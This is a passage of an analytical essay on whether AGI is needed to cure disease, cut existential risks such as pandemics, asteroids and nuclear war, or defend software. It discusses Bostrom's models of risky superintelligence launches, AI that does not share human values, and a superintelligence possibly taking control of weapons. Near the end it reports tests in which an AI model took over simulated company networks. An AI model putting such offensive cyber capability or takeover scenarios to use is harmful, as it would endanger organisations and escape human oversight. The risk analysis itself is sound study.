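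The CRISPR example shows a need for AGI less clearly than it shows a need for more intelligence in general. If the idea was available for 25 years before anyone noticed it, a larger number of biologists might have found it sooner, and so might a language model that had read all the papers. Successful scientists also attract money and good students, which helps them make a second discovery.

Amodei responds to the objection that clinical trials are slow by arguing that this is largely because most new drugs barely work. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose 10% of a group of older people would normally die within five years, and a drug halves that. A trial would need about 430 people taking the drug and 430 taking a placebo to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the drug prevented only a tenth of the deaths, the trial would need about 13,500 people in each group. Very effective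 drugs are therefore much easier to test. Covid vaccines, for example, reached patients within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome.

But the smaller trial still takes five years. The vaccine trials were quick partly because so many people were catching Covid that the difference between the groups showed within months. Governments had also paid for factories in advance. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's can't produce results that fast, because the disease develops over many years.

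### Slow feedback from human bodies

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks the claim that superintelligence would quickly cure ageing makes no sense. One of his two objections is that companies trained language models on billions of examples of writing, but nobody has billions of detailed measurements of human bodies as they age and fall ill. Reading every biology paper is no substitute for these measurements, and privacy laws rightly make them hard to collect.

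His other objection is that AI developers learn quickly from their mistakes because a person can tell at once whether a picture or a paragraph is good, whereas it may take years or decades to find out whether a treatment works and what else it does to the body. He sees no way to rush the trials, "however clever" an AI might be at finding drugs.

Supporters of AGI reply that it could run huge numbers of experiments on cells, tissue grown on chips and short-lived animals. A laboratory worm lives for two or three weeks, so a researcher can find out in about a month whether a drug extends its life. An AI might eventually simulate the body too. Miller doubts that anyone could simulate biology from first principles, because it has too many interacting levels, from molecules to organs. Results in worms are also a poor guide to results in people, and many drugs that work in mice fail in human trials.

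Miller's objection about slow feedback is more convincing for ageing than for infections, where a patient may recover in days. It is a good reason to doubt Amodei's timeline of five to ten years, but a weaker reason to think that people could manage without AGI, because slow feedback delays human researchers just as much.

His better argument on that point is about money. He estimates that moving the hundreds of billions of dollars a year now going into superintelligence to longevity research would increase the field's funding at least a hundredfold, and that researchers would probably succeed sooner. Investors wouldn't just move their money, since they expect to profit from AI in many other ways. But the baseline assumes a serious attempt, and so far there hasn't been one. For about a decade, a group led by the geneticist Nir Barzilai has wanted to test whether metformin, a cheap diabetes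 drug, delays the diseases of old age. Metformin may well not work, but testing it doesn't require AGI. The trial would follow 3,000 people for six years and cost tens of millions of dollars. Because metformin is out of patent, no company stands to gain much from paying for the trial, and in 2025 the group was still looking for the money.

### What AI-designed drugs have achieved

The clearest success so far is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for a disease that scars the lungs. One of the company's AI programs picked the target and another designed the molecule. In a Phase II trial of 71 patients, published in June 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over twelve weeks in patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. This is encouraging, but only 18 patients received that dose, and twelve weeks is short for a disease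 that lasts years.

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has got further. The drug company Takeda announced in December 2025 that the pill had succeeded in Phase III trials. It is debatable whether AI designed it, because the chemists relied mainly on software that simulates the physics of how molecules bind, with some machine learning. Other companies also already knew about the drug's target.

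Some attempts have also failed. BenevolentAI's eczema drug did no better than a placebo in 2023, and in 2025 Recursion dropped its leading candidate, a treatment for a disease of blood vessels in the brain. By the end of that year, no regulator had approved a drug that was clearly AI-designed. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that builds on AlphaFold. He had hoped to start human trials in 2025, but in January 2026 he expected them to start by the end of that year.

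In a 2024 review, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted how many AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in clinical trials. In Phase I, 21 of 24 succeeded, far above the usual rate of about half. In Phase II, 4 of 10 did, close to the usual rate. These numbers are small, and companies may have picked easier projects. They fit the idea that AI has become good at designing safe molecules with drug-like properties, but there isn't yet evidence that it can choose better targets. Even so, raising Phase I success from 54% to 87% would increase the share of drugs that get through trials and regulatory review from 12% to 19%, if nothing else changed.

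Nearly all of these drugs came from narrow systems, built to propose molecules, predict how they bind or rank targets. General-purpose models are starting to do other parts of the work. In May 2025 the research group FutureHouse reported that a set of language-model agents had read the literature on a common cause of blindness, suggested treating it with an existing glaucoma drug and analysed the laboratory results. People ran the tests, on cells rather than patients. If this approach leads to a treatment, it will be evidence that general-purpose models can help cure disease, but the ones FutureHouse used were well short of AGI.

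### Death as the disaster

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the most ambitious argument of this kind. He responds to the warning that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by arguing that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". The disaster he has in mind is ordinary death. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from age-related diseases, and everyone now alive will eventually die too.

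Bostrom compares building AGI or superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient with severe heart disease might die during the operation but will die fairly soon without it, so a large risk can be worth taking. Bostrom doesn't distinguish precisely between the two technologies, because he thinks the argument works the same way for both. He considers only people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

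His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Let L0 be people's average remaining life expectancy without it, L1 their life expectancy if it goes well, and *p* the chance that it kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *p*) × L1 > L0

so the break-even risk is 1 − L0/L1. Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, which is roughly life expectancy at birth, 73, minus the median age of the world's population, a little over 30. For L1 he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives about 1,400 years. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

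This result depends on the estimate that people could live 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom repeated the 1,400-year estimate in an interview released in November 2026 and called it perhaps "a quite conservative lower bound". IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) points out that neither the interview nor the paper offers clinical evidence that people could live that long.

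Bostrom doesn't think a 97% risk is acceptable. A reader objected that the same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live 1,400 years each. Bostrom replied that it could be "highly misleading" to call such a risk acceptable, because the model shows only when life expectancy would rise and leaves out much else that matters. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected lifespans are equal, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes in themselves.

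### When to launch

Bostrom uses the fuller models in his paper to work out when to launch AI. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but people die in the meantime. Suppose launching today would carry a 50% risk of killing everybody, and safety work reduces that risk by a twentieth each year. Waiting one year raises the chance of success from 50% to 52.5%, an improvement of a twentieth. In the model, one person in forty dies each year, so the improvement outweighs the deaths and waiting is worthwhile. After about nine years, the risk is down to 32%, and another year would improve the chance of success by only about a fortieth. Launching is then the best choice in the model, even with a 32% risk of killing everybody.

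In further versions, it is usually better to wait longer if people care less about the distant future, because those extra centuries count for less. The same is true if the thousandth year of life is worth less to them than the fiftieth. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, it makes sense to launch sooner. In another version, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, and the best choice is often to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, and lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret military programmes.

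The death rate in these models is too high for short delays. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average and the same chance of dying each year at any age, which gives a death rate of 2.5% a year. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The rate for people alive today will rise slowly as they get older. With a more realistic death rate, the best delay in the example grows from nine years to roughly twenty, and the risk at launch falls to about 17%.

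### If medicine improves without superintelligence

The heart patient in the comparison has already run out of other treatments. People alive today may not have. The table recalculates the example for higher values of L0, keeping the paper's evenly spread death rate and its 1,400 years:

| Life expectancy without superintelligence (L0) | Break-even risk, now or never | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% | Risk at launch |
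|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 97% | 9 years | 32% |
| 80 years | 94% | 19 years | 18% |
| 150 years | 89% | 31 years | 10% |
| 400 years | 71% | 53 years | 3% |

Doubling L0 to 80 years hardly changes the first answer, because 80 is still far less than 1,400. It changes the timing much more, since people who expect to live longer can wait longer for a safer system.

Ordinary medicine might also end ageing, but later. Suppose a typical person alive today has a chance *c* of living long enough to benefit. L0 is then a weighted average of 40 and 1,400 years, and the break-even risk is 97% × (1 − *c*). That is 87% if *c* is 10%, 73% if *c* is 25%, and 49% if *c* is 50%. The 97% figure therefore results mostly from assuming that only superintelligence could end ageing, which is the necessity claim itself.

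DaystarEld, a user of the forum LessWrong, made this criticism soon after the paper appeared. Bostrom models the pace of safety research in detail, with eight scenarios and several discount rates, but never estimates the probability that death rates will fall substantially in the next 20 to 40 years without superintelligence. DaystarEld says Bostrom leaves this probability "nearly unexamined" and implicitly treats it as close to zero in his main results.

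Bostrom writes that effective anti-ageing treatments could push the best launch date "out considerably", and that they might come from weaker AI or from research without AI. Even before such treatments existed, it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. They would face five years of today's risk and 45 years at a tenth of it, equal to about nine and a half years at today's risk. He also models a case in which the death rate falls to the 1,400-year level before launch. The best pauses become longer but "not dramatically so", partly because he assumes that most of the safety gains come early and that people discount the future by 3% a year.

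In reply to critics, Bostrom said that progress on longevity had been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He gave no probability, which is understandable because nobody has a good estimate, but the paper does put numbers on several other unknowns. DaystarEld gives no estimate either. Someone who thinks *c* is 2% can accept the criticism and still get almost the same answer as Bostrom.

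Bostrom also cites clinical trials as a reason AI just short of AGI wouldn't reduce deaths quickly, yet in his models deaths fall as soon as superintelligence launches. A superintelligence would presumably need some trials too. But even if its treatments took ten years to reach everyone, the break-even risk in the simplest model would fall only from 97% to 96%.

### Whose lives, and who decides?

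The answer also depends on age. Bostrom acknowledges that the old and the sick have more reason to want an early launch than the young and healthy. An 85-year-old probably won't live through another 20 years of safety research or ordinary medical progress, while a healthy 20-year-old probably will, and has far more to lose if the launch goes wrong. Bostrom argues that a society that gives priority to the worst-off should launch somewhat sooner, since they tend to have less time left.

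The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people want more than long, pleasant lives for themselves. He thinks that if you asked the average person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, or even 1%. He has no survey to support this, but it is a fair warning against inferring what people want from life expectancies.

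Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A heart patient agrees to risk his own life, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be risking everyone's. Haggstrom accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. That would be hard to organise, and it would still leave billions of people exposed to a risk they had voted against. But he is right that the surgery comparison leaves out consent, which is what makes risky surgery permissible.

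Haggstrom and many LessWrong readers object most strongly to Bostrom leaving out future people. A patient who dies in surgery can be survived by grandchildren, but if superintelligence kills everyone, there will be no future generations. Bostrom's earlier work put great weight on future people, and in 2003 he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Haggstrom accuses him of publishing a reckless conclusion that he can later describe as only the result of an assumption.

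Bostrom replied to similar complaints on LessWrong that the person-affecting view isn't the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be part of the right view, and that it's useful for philosophers to work out what each part implies. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on people alive now than on future generations. In the paper, he argues that parents' concern for their children's future is roughly offset by children's concern for their ageing parents, who need the cures soon. That is reasonable for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't address the interests of people who aren't born yet.

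Even a little concern for future people changes the result a lot. One reader tested this by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for all later generations. In the example with a 50% risk, people alive today do best if the launch comes after nine years, which gives them an average of 774 more years but carries a 32% chance of killing everyone. If they accepted an average of 696 more years, they could wait about 22 years, and that chance would fall to 16%.

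## Do pandemics, asteroids and unknown dangers call for AGI?

Some disasters could kill a large part of humanity within months. A 2026 essay in the magazine Persuasion argues that holding AI back "might inadvertently block us from precisely the tools we need" to stop them. The essay responds to Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI and wants an international treaty to ban superintelligence. It argues that the usual warnings about AI become much more plausible if "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity". AI could help develop vaccines quickly, perhaps even one that works against every dangerous virus. It might also help against asteroids, runaway climate change, and the famine that could follow if trade, electricity or banking broke down worldwide.

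The word "might" makes this a claim that AI could be useful, which is hard to dispute. It is also an odd argument against Miotti's treaty. The author calls runaway self-improvement a fallacy because nearly every process reaches a limit. If that is right, the tools the author hopes for would fall short of superintelligence, and the treaty would allow them. A much broader restriction on AI could still affect them, so we should ask what each danger requires.

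### Asteroids

An asteroid 140 metres across could devastate a region, and one more than a kilometre across could threaten civilisation. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) counts 874 known near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre and estimates that about 50 remain undiscovered, so astronomers have found about 95% of them. They have found about 45% of those larger than 140 metres, with 11,373 known and an estimated 14,000 still to find. NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, put that share at about 40% in February 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026).

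NASA has estimated that a complete catalogue of asteroids at least 140 metres wide would remove 99% of the risk from undetected asteroids. Completing it mostly requires better telescopes. The new Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should raise the share of these asteroids that have been found to about 70%, according to Lrytas' *Jau renka kosminį asteroidų derlių* (2026). NASA also plans to launch a space telescope called NEO Surveyor in September 2027. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* explains that it will detect the heat asteroids give off, so it can find ones as dark as coal and look closer to the Sun than ground-based telescopes can.

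Engineers have also shown that they can push an asteroid. On 26 September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a 151-metre asteroid that orbits a larger one. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by 33 minutes, or nearly 5%, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026).

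That is a large change, but to a very slow orbit, and DART altered the asteroid's speed by only about 2.7 millimetres a second. For an asteroid travelling round the Sun, a push along its path also changes how long each orbit takes, which roughly triples the distance it drifts from its old course. A push as strong as DART's would therefore move an asteroid about 2,600 kilometres in ten years, and by the radius of the Earth in about 25. Several heavier spacecraft could move it that far sooner. To deflect an asteroid a kilometre wide, which has nearly 300 times the mass of Dimorphos, engineers would probably have to use a nuclear explosion.

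A European spacecraft, Hera, reached Dimorphos in late 2026 to see what DART had done. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) reports that the crater stretches across the asteroid's whole width, that Dimorphos is tumbling, and that hundreds of boulders surround the asteroid pair. Debris flying backwards from the crater pushed Dimorphos forwards, as exhaust pushes a rocket, and probably made the total push two to five times as strong as DART's own. Hera will measure the asteroid's mass so that researchers can narrow that range. Simon Green, a scientist on the mission, told Business Today that this would help predict what would happen "if we had to hit another asteroid".

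Nobody has a deflection spacecraft ready to launch, though. An AGI could design one, but so can the engineers who designed DART. They need an order to build it. Comets are harder to deflect because they can arrive from the outer solar system with perhaps a year's warning. Better software might spot one a little sooner, but that wouldn't help unless a rocket was already waiting.

### Delay, detect, defend

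The essay in Persuasion relies most on pandemics, and its author admits that the same AI could help somebody design a deadly virus. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worries that somebody could cause a pandemic even without AI. He estimated in 2022 that perhaps 30,000 people had the skills to assemble a virus from its published genetic sequence. Nobody had yet identified a virus that was likely to cause a new pandemic. If somebody published a list of such viruses, one person could release several at once in different airports. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) proposes a defence in three parts, none of which needs AGI.

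The "delay" part keeps dangerous knowledge and materials out of reach for as long as possible. Governments would stop funding searches for viruses that could cause pandemics and sign a treaty against the key experiments. Companies that make custom DNA would have to check each order against a list of hazards. He thinks universal checks could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold, at almost no cost to governments.

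To detect an outbreak early, workers would collect sewage from airports and arriving aircraft every day. A machine would sequence fragments of genetic material from all the organisms in it, and software would flag fragments that were becoming more common. Most fragments come from harmless microbes and stay about equally common, but those from a virus that doubles every three days become about a thousand times as common in a month. Because the software tracks growth instead of searching for a particular germ, it could find a virus nobody had seen before, or one like HIV that spreads for years before people fall ill. Esvelt estimated that covering all 328 places where travellers and goods enter the United States would cost under $1 billion a year, and that a basic global network could cost tens of millions. At the time, countries were mainly setting up sewage monitoring for germs they already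 knew.

The "defend" part starts by giving respirators to the workers who supply food, water, power, policing and health care. In these respirators, a battery-powered fan pushes filtered air into a mask. Esvelt roughly estimates that somebody in a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to 10,000 infectious units of virus, and that a good respirator would reduce that to between one and six. Even that could infect the wearer, so he suggests adding germicidal lights to the device. He wrote that a respirator good enough for the worst pandemics did not exist yet but could probably be built without a fundamental advance.

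He estimates that a stockpile for essential workers, about a seventh of the population, would cost less than $300 per person. For the United States, that comes to about $15 billion if he means per worker, or $100 billion if he means per resident. Both sums are large, but far smaller than the trillions that Covid cost the country.

Everyone else would get some protection from ceiling lamps. Ultraviolet light at a wavelength of about 222 nanometres kills viruses in the air but can't get through the outermost layer of skin or eyes. A dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre kills about 90% of airborne germs. One American safety body allows 478 millijoules per square centimetre on the skin over a day. Spread over eight hours, that is enough to kill 90% of the germs every minute or two. An international body allowed only 23, and at that rate killing 90% would take 20 to 40 minutes. Better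 safety studies could therefore matter as much as better lamps.

The lamps aren't ready for every building. In 2022 they cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year for each 100 square metres. LEDs might do the job far more cheaply, but they needed to become about 50 times as efficient. Nobody had tested how much the light reduces infections among people. A company with several offices could find out by installing lamps in every office, turning them on in half the offices, and testing staff for infections for a year.

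Esvelt concludes that people could build a civilisation "virtually immune to the catastrophic misuse of biology". His evidence doesn't justify that much confidence, and he co-founded two organisations that work on these defences. But the remaining work is mostly trials, engineering and purchasing. AI could help with some of it, such as spotting genetic sequences that are becoming more common in sewage, but a narrow system would be enough for that.

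### How long a vaccine takes

Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid virus on 11 January 2020. Moderna and US government scientists settled on a vaccine design two days later. The first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March, the large trial began in late July, and US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Design took two of the 342 days between the genome's publication and authorisation. Factories then needed time to make enough doses, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid vaccine.

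An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would therefore have saved two days. The design was quick only because researchers had spent years studying related viruses, and AI could speed up that preparation for other virus families. Testing and delivery would still be slow compared with the spread of the virus. Esvelt notes that governments want vaccines within 100 days of sequencing a new virus's genome. The omicron variant infected about a quarter of people in the United States in the 100 days after scientists sequenced it.

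A universal vaccine would avoid this problem, because people could take it before an outbreak. It is the best example in the Persuasion essay, since nobody knows how to make one and decades of work haven't produced even a vaccine against HIV. A very capable AI might find the missing idea, but so might immunologists with narrower tools. A skilled attacker could also try to engineer a virus that the vaccine doesn't stop. Esvelt thinks some viruses will defeat any drug or vaccine, so he prefers to keep people from catching them.

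### Famine

War has caused most recent famines, not a worldwide lack of food. In Sudan, where UN-backed monitors confirmed a famine in 2024, a civil war had driven farmers off their land and fighters had blocked aid deliveries, which a better crop would not have prevented.

A nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption could cause a true food shortage by blocking sunlight for several years. People now feed about a third of the world's cereals to animals and could eat much of that themselves. Governments could also store more grain, and researchers have suggested growing seaweed and making sugar from wood. These measures might not feed everyone after the worst kind of nuclear war. An AI could plan the rationing and work out which factories to convert, but it would help most by doing this years before the disaster, when people could do it too.

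### Smallpox and the ozone layer

Smallpox killed perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. Edward Jenner had shown in 1796 how to prevent it, but more than 10 million people a year were still catching it in 1967, when the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign. Health workers used freeze-dried vaccine that survived the heat and a simple forked needle that volunteers could learn to use quickly. When they found a case, they vaccinated the people around it instead of trying to reach the whole country. The Soviet Union and the United States both contributed, even during the Cold War. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the campaign cost roughly $300 million.

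Countries have protected the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, mainly through an international agreement. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans were destroying it. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol to cut the gases. Every UN member has since joined. Countries have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls, and scientists expect the ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

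Both successes involved some invention. The heat-resistant vaccine improved on Jenner's, and chemical companies developed many of the replacement gases because they expected a ban, so it is fair to count ordinary research as part of the baseline. But these were also favourable cases. Smallpox has no animal host and leaves visible marks, and only a few companies made most of the ozone-destroying gases. Climate change and tuberculosis would suggest a gloomier view of what people do with methods they already have.

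### Many small dangers

The combined risk from many dangers is a better argument for AGI than any of these examples. The world faces many dangers every year, including some that nobody has thought of, and a superintelligence might end them all, even if no single one requires AGI.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk. A state risk comes from being in a certain situation and grows with the time spent there, while a step risk comes from moving from one situation to another and ends when the move is complete. A family living beside a volcano faces a state risk, because the chance that it erupts while they are there grows with every year they stay. If the only way out is an icy mountain road, the drive is a step risk, and whether it is worth taking depends partly on how long they would otherwise stay.

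Asteroids are a state risk, and nuclear war mostly is too. Building the first superintelligence is a step risk, at least if it goes well enough to leave people safe afterwards.

Suppose all the dangers other than AI add up to a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster that ends civilisation. The chance of getting through a century is then 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so the risk over the century is about 9.5%. Over a thousand years, it is about 63%. If building AGI carries a one-off risk of 5% and then ends every other danger, it is the safer choice over either period, even though 0.1% a year sounds small beside 5%.

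This argument is hard to answer with a list like Esvelt's because it doesn't rely on any particular alternative failing. But it does depend on where the yearly risk comes from.

### Ord's estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gives the best-known estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. Ord uses the term for events that either kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

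| Source of risk | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Exploding star | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| AI that doesn't share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Other human-made dangers he could name | 1 in 50 |
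| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. The estimates for natural risks have the best support, because humans have survived these risks for about 200,000 years. Most of the others are based on his judgement. In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he said that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, and he saw both good and bad news on pandemics and AI. He gave few numbers for these changes.

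Asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars together pose a risk of about 1 in 10,000, which is less than a thousandth of his total. Adding natural pandemics only doubles that, so a superintelligence that protected people perfectly from natural risks would barely change the total.

The risks other than AI add up to about 9% over the century, close to the invented figure of 0.1% a year. Ord puts the risk from AI at 10%, but he assumes roughly even odds that AI able to outperform people at almost everything will arrive this century, which implies a risk of about 20% if it does. On these numbers, building it to escape the other dangers would add more risk over one century than it could remove. At 0.1% a year, the other dangers would take about 220 years to add up to 20%.

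Somebody who trusts AI companies more than Ord does can use 2% instead and get the opposite answer. Either way, almost all of the benefit comes from stopping people from harming each other. Deflecting an asteroid takes a spacecraft, but ending the risk of nuclear war requires governments to give up their weapons or lose the ability to use them. Governments already know how to dismantle a warhead, so a superintelligence would have to persuade them to do it, make the weapons useless, or take control. Supporters of the argument seldom say which they have in mind.

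### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In Ord's table, unforeseen dangers carry as much risk as engineered pandemics. Bostrom's 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes how such a danger might arise. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning good for people, and some grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People haven't invented one yet, but they couldn't uninvent it if they did.

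His main example is a world where nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones need enriched uranium or plutonium, which only states have managed to produce. Physicists didn't know in advance that the weapons would be so hard to make. If anybody could have made a bomb in a kitchen from common materials, a few angry people in each country could have destroyed many cities.

Bostrom hypothesizes that continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He lists three features of the present world that would have to change: states can't reliably stop individuals from doing something dangerous in secret, the world can't reliably make all states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody would use almost any weapon. A supporter of AGI could say that a superintelligence would invent a defence before anyone invented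 the dangerous technology. That might work for a virus, but it is less promising for a bomb made in a kitchen, since the only defence against an explosion may be to prevent it.

Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technology, reducing the number of people with dangerous motives, policing that can stop nearly any plot, and effective global government. He thinks the first two have limited potential. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and officials step in when software detects suspicious behaviour. AI would do much of the monitoring, but software that recognises objects and speech could do a lot of it without being AGI. Governments would still have to decide to build such a system, and most people would have good reasons to refuse it. Bostrom presents it as an option to weigh against the danger of tyranny.

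*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* calls the vulnerable world hypothesis "a wet blanket thrown over Enlightenment values", meaning political liberty and technological progress. This fairly describes what people would have to give up if they acted on the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that no technology would devastate civilization by default. The hypothesis is also a problem for supporters of AGI. If AI speeds up research as much as they hope, people will invent technologies faster, including any that are this dangerous, and AGI itself might be one of them.

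### Lowering the risk, and waiting

The choice between a 9.5% risk and a 5% risk leaves out other ways to lower the yearly risk, such as better pandemic defences and arms control. If these halved that risk to 0.05%, the risk over the century would be about 4.9%, roughly the same as the one-off risk from AGI.

They can also wait, because safety research may lower the step risk in the meantime. If such research cuts the 5% risk from AGI by a tenth of its remaining value each year, the first year of waiting removes half a percentage point of that risk and adds only 0.1 points of risk from everything else. Waiting stays worthwhile for about 16 years, by which time the risk from AGI has fallen to about 0.9%. Bostrom's paper on timing considers the same kind of trade-off, but waiting does much less harm here because this calculation counts only disasters that end civilisation, not ordinary deaths.

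| Plan | Risk over 100 years |
|---|---|
| Never build AGI, yearly risk stays at 0.1% | 9.5% |
| Never build AGI, other methods halve the yearly risk | 4.9% |
| Build now, AGI ends all other dangers | 5.0% |
| Build now, AGI only halves the other dangers | 9.6% |
| Build now, AGI ends the old dangers but adds 0.1% a year | 14.0% |
| Wait 16 years, then AGI ends all other dangers | 2.5% |
| Halve the yearly risk, wait 22 years, then AGI ends all other dangers | 1.6% |

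In this example, the best plan includes AGI. The case is stronger over a thousand years, because even a yearly risk of 0.05% adds up to a 39% risk. Anyone who cares about the distant future and thinks people can't get the yearly risk close to zero by themselves has a reason to want a superintelligence eventually, but a much weaker reason to want one soon.

Waiting helps only if people use the time to make AGI safer. If safety research stalled and the risk from AGI stayed at 5%, each extra year would only add 0.1 percentage points of risk. The same would happen if careful companies waited and a careless one built AGI anyway. A supporter of building now could argue that both are likely, but that is a claim about how companies and governments behave. Other people can check the claim and perhaps change the behavior.

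The most doubtful assumption is that the danger from AGI ends once somebody has built it safely. Before the first nuclear bomb was tested in 1945, a few physicists worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere. It didn't, but the bomb created a risk of nuclear war that has continued ever since. AGI could also create a lasting risk. Even if the first system were safe, another company could build a less safe one, or people could use AI to carry out attacks.

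## Is advanced AI needed to protect people from advanced AI?

Unlike an asteroid impact, an attack that uses AI can happen only if somebody first builds the AI. Anyone who claims that only advanced AI can protect people from advanced AI is therefore also assuming that somebody will build the dangerous kind anyway.

A hospital can reasonably assume that others will have dangerous AI whatever it does, because it can't stop a criminal gang from getting hold of a powerful model. An AI company has a weaker case for saying that its rivals will build dangerous AI if it doesn't, because its rivals say the same about it, and each company's work makes the others' claim more believable. Governments have the weakest case for assuming this, because they could restrict all the companies at once.

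The answer also depends on whether the dangerous AI exists yet. OpenAI's agents showed at Hugging Face that AI can already break into computers, so defenders have to deal with that threat. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so people can still ask whether to build one at all.

### Finding flaws before attackers do

In computer security, the claim is that only AI can find and repair software flaws as fast as attackers with AI can exploit them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an Anthropic model as an attacker in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. In three of ten attempts, it also took over a simulated company network built by AISI, a 32-step task that would take a person about 20 hours. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude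 Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that by May a newer version took over the same network in six of ten attempts, and also took over a second network that no model had beaten before.

These networks were easier targets than many real ones because no defenders were watching and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended companies once it has access to their networks, but that its performance against good defences is still unknown.

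Anthropic announced the model together with Project Glasswing, which gives organisations such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation early access so they can fix their software before attackers have a similar model. OpenAI has a comparable scheme for vetted security researchers. A head start helps only if people install the fixes. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted at least a third of hospital trusts in England through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Finding the flaw sooner wouldn't have helped a hospital that hadn't installed the update. AISI's own advice to organisations is mostly old: install updates, control who has access, configure systems securely and keep good logs.

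AISI let the model use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that AI companies charge for) in each attempt on a network, and results were still improving at that limit. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders must now spend more on looking for flaws than attackers do. If so, a poor hospital would lose to a rich attacker. But a software company can protect all its customers by searching its code once, and the outcome also depends on how many flaws there are to find.

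Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the defender's AI finds and fixes 90 of them. If the attacker's AI has an even chance of finding each of the other ten, the chance that it finds none is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. Now suppose the developers had written the program in a way that prevented 80 of the flaws. The defender's AI fixes 18 of the remaining 20, and the attacker's AI has a 25% chance of finding neither of the last two. The program is much safer, even though the defender's AI still fixes 90% of the flaws it faces.

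### Removing whole kinds of flaw

Developers already know how to prevent many security flaws. In languages such as C and C++, programmers must ensure that a program never writes outside the memory it has reserved or uses memory it has already released. They often get this wrong, and Google says such mistakes typically account for 70% of security flaws across the industry. Rust, a newer language, has a compiler (the software that turns code into a working program) that rejects most code with these mistakes.

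Since 2019, Google has written more and more of Android's new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages. The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* reports that memory vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 (76% of all vulnerabilities) to fewer than 50 in 2024 (24%). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. Google mostly left the old code alone because developers gradually find and fix its flaws.

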